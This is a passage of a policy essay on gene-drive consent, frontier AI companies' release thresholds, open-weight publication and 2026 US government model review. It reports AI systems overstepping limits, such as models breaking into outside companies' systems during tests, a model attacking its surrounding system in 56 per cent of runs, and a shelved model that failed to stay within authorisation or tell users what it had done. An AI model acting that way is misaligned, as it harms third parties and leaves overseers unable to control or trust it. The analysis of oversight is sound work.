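No one has released a gene drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, according to UA.News, and Ugandan scientists are studying the male-biased strain indoors.

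### Who can consent

A village can reasonably agree to a trial whose effects stay in or near it, but not on behalf of people hundreds of kilometres away whom a gene drive might reach in a few years. The 2018 decision gives those people little protection, since it mentions indigenous peoples and local communities and leaves the details to national law. The convention's biosafety protocol requires governments to notify neighbouring countries if a release may cross a border, but does not give those countries a veto.

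A veto would create its own injustice, because one reluctant government could keep an effective tool against malaria from all the others. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Without a veto, though, a single government could decide for the whole region by going ahead with a release. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, told reporters that African countries should assess the evidence, own the data and make the final decision. He also asked who would pay for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release. UA.News reports that Ali Tapsoba, of the Burkinabè coalition, wants a moratorium because the ecological effects are unpredictable.

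The most defensible rule ties consent to how far an organism can spread. Local and national approval may be enough for a strain that dies out. A self-sustaining drive calls for agreement among the countries where the species lives, because no country could withdraw its consent after the release. That agreement would probably have to come through a regional body that can decide without unanimity. About 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra in May 2026 to discuss regulation, but experts at a workshop cannot give consent on behalf of their countries.

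Heritable editing raises the problem of consent across generations. Parents can consent for a child, as they do for other medical treatment, but the child may later refuse the lifelong monitoring that the Commission considered vital, and later descendants have no say. But editing would have little direct effect on neighbouring countries for a long time, so the Commission had a better case for leaving the final decision to each nation than the biodiversity convention has for doing so with gene drives.

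## AI companies' own release conditions

The largest AI developers, like the embryo-editing start-up Preventive, have promised to hold back under certain conditions, but they decide for themselves whether those conditions are met. Anthropic published the first set of promises in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December.

These promises set conditions in advance, in if-then form. If a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before training the model further, using it internally or releasing it. Safeguards matter before release too, because a thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a model used inside the company may take actions nobody authorised.

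### One threshold from each company

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. Before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

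OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

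That wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the halt lasts only until the company has written its own standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards against misuse of High models, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also describes misuse as a fairly low-stakes problem for hosted models, since the developer would probably notice small abuses and withdraw the model before large ones occurred.

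The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider the automated research threshold met if its models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five.

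Anthropic will also consider the condition met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible reason. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Once a model crosses this threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and won't make its users, anyone who steals it, or the developer's own staff much more likely to cause one. The argument would probably require controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone. Its own plans are more modest and include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search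 the logs for threats.

| Part | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical in one of three areas | A model crosses one of four thresholds |
| Evidence | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of much more capable models |
| Decider | OpenAI's leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
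| Default | The model waits until the leaders find the safeguards sufficient | No general promise to wait |
| Sanction | None in the framework | None in the policy, though staff can report breaches |
| Exit | A finding that the safeguards suffice, or a new framework | A new policy, which the board must approve |

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the containment levels of biology laboratories. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, explains in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards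 that kept the risk acceptable.

If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights. Under a footnote already in the pledge, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit the danger and press the US government to act.

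The company had loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to run tests when they should have been improving them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance.

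On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its third security level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change. It thought the danger at that stage came from many users getting around the safeguards, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. But when a company changes a requirement a week before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet.

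Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the pledge itself. Anthropic now publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and the Risk Reports. It kept two promises to delay, both only for models past the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
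- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, or when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Those are probably the most likely situations, and also the ones in which a company would be most tempted to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

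Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for models that did not exist yet.

The argument has some force, especially for misuse. If a rival already offers the same help with weapons to anyone who asks, one more source adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for sabotage or loss of control, because each badly controlled system adds its own chance of disaster, however many others there are.

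Anthropic also gave up the pledge before anyone could see whether a pause would have failed, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company, and a company that kept its promise then would have given governments strong evidence that its warnings were serious.

### If a competitor releases first

OpenAI's framework has a clause for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the post announcing the 2025 version, OpenAI said it might then adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

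Fortune (2025) reported that under this clause OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had released a similar one, and that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The policies differ a little less than this suggests, because the 2023 ratings that governed release took safeguards into account, whereas the 2025 thresholds describe what a model can do without them.

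Google DeepMind took a broader position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This wording could apply before any rival had released anything, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival's release. Anthropic, by contrast, accepts no general duty to delay in its policy, but promises to delay if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

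In each case the company judges its rivals' safety, usually with little information. OpenAI's conditions are the most useful to outsiders because they require a public announcement. But even OpenAI's clause makes the least careful developer the reference point for the others. If that developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may weaken its own as long as they remain slightly stronger.

### Mythos Preview

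The companies' decisions in 2026 did not follow their written conditions closely. In April Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose this first restriction itself, and the federal government later made its own decisions about Mythos.

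None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so the policy did not require the restriction. This is evidence that a company may hold back a model even when no rule requires it, and that the policy did not cover the danger that mattered first. Another company could have followed the same policy and still sold the model to everyone.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework did have the relevant threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

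OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after other models broke into an outside company's systems during a test. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the work would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

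OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

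OpenAI concluded in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests where people tried to trick it, the model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also relied on separate programs that screen conversations and on removing abusive users. In another test, models faced very hard tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

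OpenAI began the release two days later. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got the model first and that other paying customers would follow, except those on the cheapest plans. Free users were also excluded. Only a small group of testers received the strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI staged the release of those capabilities but put the model itself on general sale within days. It could give customers different capabilities because it hosted the model.

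Whether OpenAI kept its own condition depends on when the condition began to apply. On a strict reading, the company should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August, when it first suspected the model was Critical, and waited until it had a Critical standard. Instead it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI could reply that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and that by then the company had decided what safeguards such a model needed.

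The reply is defensible, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. A company never has to halt if it announces the dangerous capability and adequate safeguards on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the company was revising the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. The delays were real and probably expensive. They came from the company's judgement, prompted by the framework, that its security was too weak.

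### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. None of the framework's three areas concerns whether a model keeps to its instructions. As with Mythos Preview, the developer's thresholds did not cover its reason for holding the model back.

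OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg reported that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is mostly about office work, science and lower prices. OpenAI published no threshold for staying within scope, so customers had no standard for judging whether the new model had passed where the old one failed.

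The Russian-language technology site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical for cyberattacks. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work. If the report is right, a rating that had delayed one model in August applied to a product for ordinary subscribers eleven weeks after the rating was first used. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but a Critical rating no longer means that a model will be hard to get.

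InfoCity also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public OpenAI model rated High for self-improvement. The 2025 framework required better protection against theft for models with that rating but set no further condition for their release.

### Outside evaluators

In November OpenAI named four organisations that would work with access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

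- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
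- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see training data, source code and intermediate versions of a model, and can question the engineers. This is much better evidence than outsiders usually get, and METR can start before a model is finished. OpenAI connected the programme to the White House accord it had signed in September. The four evaluators advise OpenAI but cannot stop a release. OpenAI's leaders make that decision, subject to a committee of the company's board.

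Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must use at least one reviewer when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, approves the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review at other times.

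These reviewers cannot stop a release either, and they may report too late to influence one. They receive the document up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

The Trust has the closest thing to an outside veto. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This requirement is a real check on the argument most open to abuse, but it does not apply when executives conclude that the risk is low.

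### Whether a promise binds its author

The companies argue that they need flexibility because they wrote their early rules about models nobody had seen. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not require them. It has reworded its automated-research threshold twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model that speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other causes slow progress by as much.

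A company that could not correct mistakes in its release conditions might stop work because of a harmless model, or watch only for the dangers it had listed in 2023. The decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra support this view, since both companies used their discretion to be more careful than their rules required.

The same discretion allows the companies to be less careful, and they have strong reasons to be. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public. Neither company needs an outsider's consent to loosen its rules. Anthropic does publish each new version of its rules, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, and its board must approve the version after consulting the Trust. NIH, by contrast, debated changes to its recombinant DNA guidelines in public before adopting them,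 and most of the scientists who wanted looser rules did not work for NIH.

A promise that a company can rewrite still constrains it to some extent, because employees and journalists can compare versions and the company has to explain why it weakened a rule. But this scrutiny works less well against a series of small changes that each have a sensible reason than against a change that immediately looks bad. A stronger arrangement would let companies revise their tests freely but bar them from applying a looser rule to a model already under review. That would have delayed the benefit of Anthropic's May 2025 change by one model, which seems a small drawback.

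Legislators have begun to make the promises enforceable. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) restated parts of its framework in a separate document to meet the Californian and European rules. California requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can fine them if they do not. Developers may still change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law binds them only to the current version.

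## Publishing model weights

A company that hosts its models can respond to a fault it discovers after release. In July 2026 Meta gave outside developers access to a hosted model, Muse Spark 1.1. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a few weeks later that the model had reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta could still restrict or withdraw that model, but it also planned to publish the weights of a newer version, which it could not restrict or withdraw if a fault were found after release.

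### What a developer gives up

Publishing weights is the clearest example of an irreversible AI release because nobody can recall the copies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, gives an example in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights. The French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take the model down.

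A developer that has published a model's weights cannot make anyone install a correction. If a hosted model turns out to help with a new kind of attack, the provider can change it for every user the same day. With published weights, the developer can only offer a safer version, and anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep using it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove those refusals quickly and cheaply. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release in August 2025. Licences also offer little protection. Chinese researchers reportedly adapted a Meta model for military use although its licence forbade this.

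Users also trick hosted models into answering forbidden requests, but the provider can repair the weakness.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In 2019 OpenAI tried to reduce the risk by publishing its model GPT-2 in stages. GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing English, and the company feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI could not take back any of these versions, but each was only somewhat more capable than the last, and the company could stop before publishing the next.

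OpenAI and its research partners used the intervals between releases to study the model. In a survey by Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detection program recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

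OpenAI also learned from the episode how little one developer's delay can achieve. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI published the original. Little harm followed, and some critics said OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. But OpenAI could not have known in February whether harm would follow, and the delay gave it time to check. It published no more language model weights until gpt-oss.

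### NTIA's advice to monitor

By 2024 several companies were publishing much stronger models, and President Biden had asked NTIA what the government should do about them. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised against restrictions for now. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It added that a ban would hamper the research that could provide that evidence.

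NTIA wanted the government to monitor the models instead. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would have to consider acting, for example by allowing only hosted access to certain models. This is weaker than a pre-committed condition because it would not require them to act.

The plan relies on open models trailing closed ones, so that officials can study the best closed models to see what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and admitted that the government did not yet have the staff or expertise to use it well.

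NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting a model "might arise only after" it is out. Monitoring preserves the option of restricting future models, but a model can no longer be restricted once its weights are published.

### What a release adds

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater with published weights than with hosted access, exceeded the risk from other technology such as search engines, and would grow with future open models beyond the risk from those already published. If an existing open model explains a dangerous technique as well as a new one would, blocking the new one does not make the technique harder to learn. But NTIA warned that having one unsafe model already available does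 not make it wise to publish another.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing the gpt-oss weights the company asked whether attackers could raise the larger model to the company's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

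In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined a skilled team that had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused requests, then trained copies of it further in biology and in hacking. They compared these with o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

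| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point above o3, and about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek's R1 |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above R1 with web access |
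| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3; an estimated 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, as for o3 |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold, and the company published the model. The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team gave only its own model extra training. The Chinese models would probably have scored higher with similar training, so the tests may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

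The absolute result is less certain because, as Wallace and colleagues admit, attackers with better data and tools might get more capability out of the model. OpenAI's conclusion also has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

Petropoulos and colleagues criticize OpenAI for judging itself by its own framework. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI published both the recommendations it accepted and those it rejected, but the experts could not stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests.

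A marginal test can also permit a large total increase through small steps. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most *m* points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. If the best score is now *c*, then after *n* releases it could be as high as:

*c* + *nm*

If each release may raise the score by up to 3 points, ten releases could raise it by 30 even though each one passed. Wallace and colleagues also warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too. A fixed ceiling on the score would do this, because a model above it would fail even if it were only slightly more dangerous than the last.

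### Safeguards that survive publication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rated ways to make open models safer in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It identified two as especially important. One is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers can alter the model as an attacker would, instead of only asking it questions. The institute described its ratings as best guesses and said that no current method guarantees safety.

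The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project involving the institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords to remove about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

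The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 rounds of it, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred rounds. Even harmless further training undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

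This is a large improvement, though the attack used fairly little computing. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors, far less than the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined. The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would give 25. A much stronger model might infer some of what the filter removed.

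Filtering also did not stop models from using a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, helped with this, but no defence worked against further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is more reassuring for simple facts than for a long project on which the model could advise at every stage.

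Partly filtering training data seems to do little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This is consistent with half of a large collection still leaving plenty to learn from. Filtering probably also works better for biology than for hacking, which relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

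### Tiers of openness

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers base each model's openness on how safe they can show it to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only verified researchers could download it, as happens with some medical databases. Other researchers could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Developers would withhold any model they could not release safely.

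The think tank wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. It argues for common standards mainly because companies are inconsistent. In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that month, and by July it ranked above Opus 4 on one index of general ability. That index does not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but nobody was required to check before DeepSeek published it.

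A sandbox is safer than a verified download because it is a form of hosted access, which its operator can close. A verified download relies on every recipient keeping the weights secret. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked it within about a week. The verified-download tier therefore needs tests almost as strict as those for full publication, or security that most universities lack.

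| Part | OpenAI's gpt-oss decision, 2025 | NTIA's plan, 2024 | Centre for Future Generations' tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to publish weights | A risk indicator crosses its threshold | A model exceeds a safety threshold |
| Evidence | Tests of deliberately altered models | Monitoring of open and closed models | Risk assessment under shared standards |
| Decider | OpenAI's leaders, after internal advice | The federal government | The developer at first, perhaps regulators later |
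| Default | The weights stay private | Publication goes ahead | Access stays limited until the developer shows that more is safe |
| Sanction | None outside the company | None specified | None specified |
| Exit | OpenAI may retest a model it has held back | The government revises its thresholds | A model moves to a more open tier as safeguards improve |

### What four months can buy

The value of withholding a model's weights depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

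The leading closed developer gains roughly those four months by keeping its weights private while others publish theirs. A review that blocks one open developer's release may gain less time. If that developer's closest open rival is six weeks behind, the block delays public access to that level of ability by about six weeks.

A short delay is useful if defenders have a specific job to do. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to allow time for such fixes. But four months is too short to develop new vaccines or pass laws on the sale of synthetic DNA. The delay also gives defenders a deadline, because if the average lag applied to hacking, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, without the screening and account bans that OpenAI relied on.

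The lag may be different for dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects says the general gap has been three to seven months since DeepSeek's first R1. It also argues that the usual comparisons are incomplete because they test models in simple standard set-ups, without the tools the models were trained to use.

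An approval requirement that covered every developer near the frontier could gain much more time than one that covered only some of them, since no rival could end the delay by publishing. It would also have greater drawbacks, because nobody could use the weights in the meantime.

### The case for leaving weights open

Research would be the first to suffer if developers withheld weights. Scientists with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model and test defences against tampering. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that restrictions could slow work on safety and security. A sandbox would preserve some of this research, but the developer would decide who could do it and which experiments to allow.

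Open weights also help smaller companies compete. These companies can adapt a model without training one from scratch, and a hospital or bank can run it without sending private data to the developer. If the best models were available only as hosted services, a few companies could decide who used them and at what price. The limits on Mythos Preview and on Astra's strongest cyber capabilities were probably wise, but they gave Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over everyone else's defences.

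For now, a review requirement would affect only the most dangerous models, as its supporters usually point out. But Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continues. A fixed capability ceiling would then cover a growing share of useful models, unless safeguards or society's defences improved enough to justify raising it.

Another objection is that an American ban would not stop Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open models, from publishing more. NTIA feared that restrictions could also drive researchers and investment abroad. Some opponents argue that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as free speech, as some courts have found for computer code.

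*Responsibility follows control*, an essay from 2026 by Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, combines several of these arguments. He would regulate each person or company according to what they control. Developers would answer for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product makers for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. A government should block publication only if it has clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

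- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other available tools?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or channel?

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model was this dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be. He noted that more than 230 companies and organisations had signed a letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting to ban open models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

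The two questions are good ones, but the standard of proof is too high for an irreversible release. In the earlier worked example, a 10 per cent chance of disaster justified waiting for a review. A government that needed clear evidence of danger would have to let that release proceed. Before publication, the developer holds most of the evidence. The test can work only if developers are required to examine their models before publishing them and to wait while someone else reads the results.

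MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was responding to the reported exclusion of open weights from the federal government's reviews. He rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, replying that people can get around safeguards on closed models too. The comparison is weak because the provider of a closed model can notice and respond. A better reply is that reviewers should test what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did.

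MacCarthy also disputes the claim that nobody could enforce a ban. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large American cloud services, and US law can reach both. To cover companies and laboratories abroad, he wants cooperation with China and would require a safety review before any model could be sold in the United States.

Banning a model after its weights are published would keep it away from most businesses and many criminals. It would do much less to stop a determined group that needs only one copy, especially if the model is small. The smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so its users don't need a cloud service that could refuse them. A ban is therefore much more effective before publication, but only until another developer publishes an equally good model.

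## White House review of new models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to influence when the strongest AI models went on sale, through a review process that was formally voluntary. The process covered hosted models but reportedly left out open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. Officials had started work on it after Anthropic announced in April how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking.

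### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department already had a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

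NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed classified testing.

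CAISI could advise a developer, but the announcement mentioned no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements also did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

### From 90 days to 30

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which advanced systems would have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then stressed that the aim was to support innovation, not bureaucracy. Castro recounts both statements in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*.

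The White House showed companies a draft order on 19 May. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Lawfare reported that President Trump had planned to sign the order in front of company leaders on 21 May, but that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the leaders were already flying to Washington.

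Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the executive order.

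Trump signed a revised version of the executive order without a ceremony on 2 June. It provides for a review of up to 30 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing in the earlier draft as mandatory, but Lawfare describes the process as voluntary, so it is unclear whether Trump dropped a legal requirement or only shortened the review.

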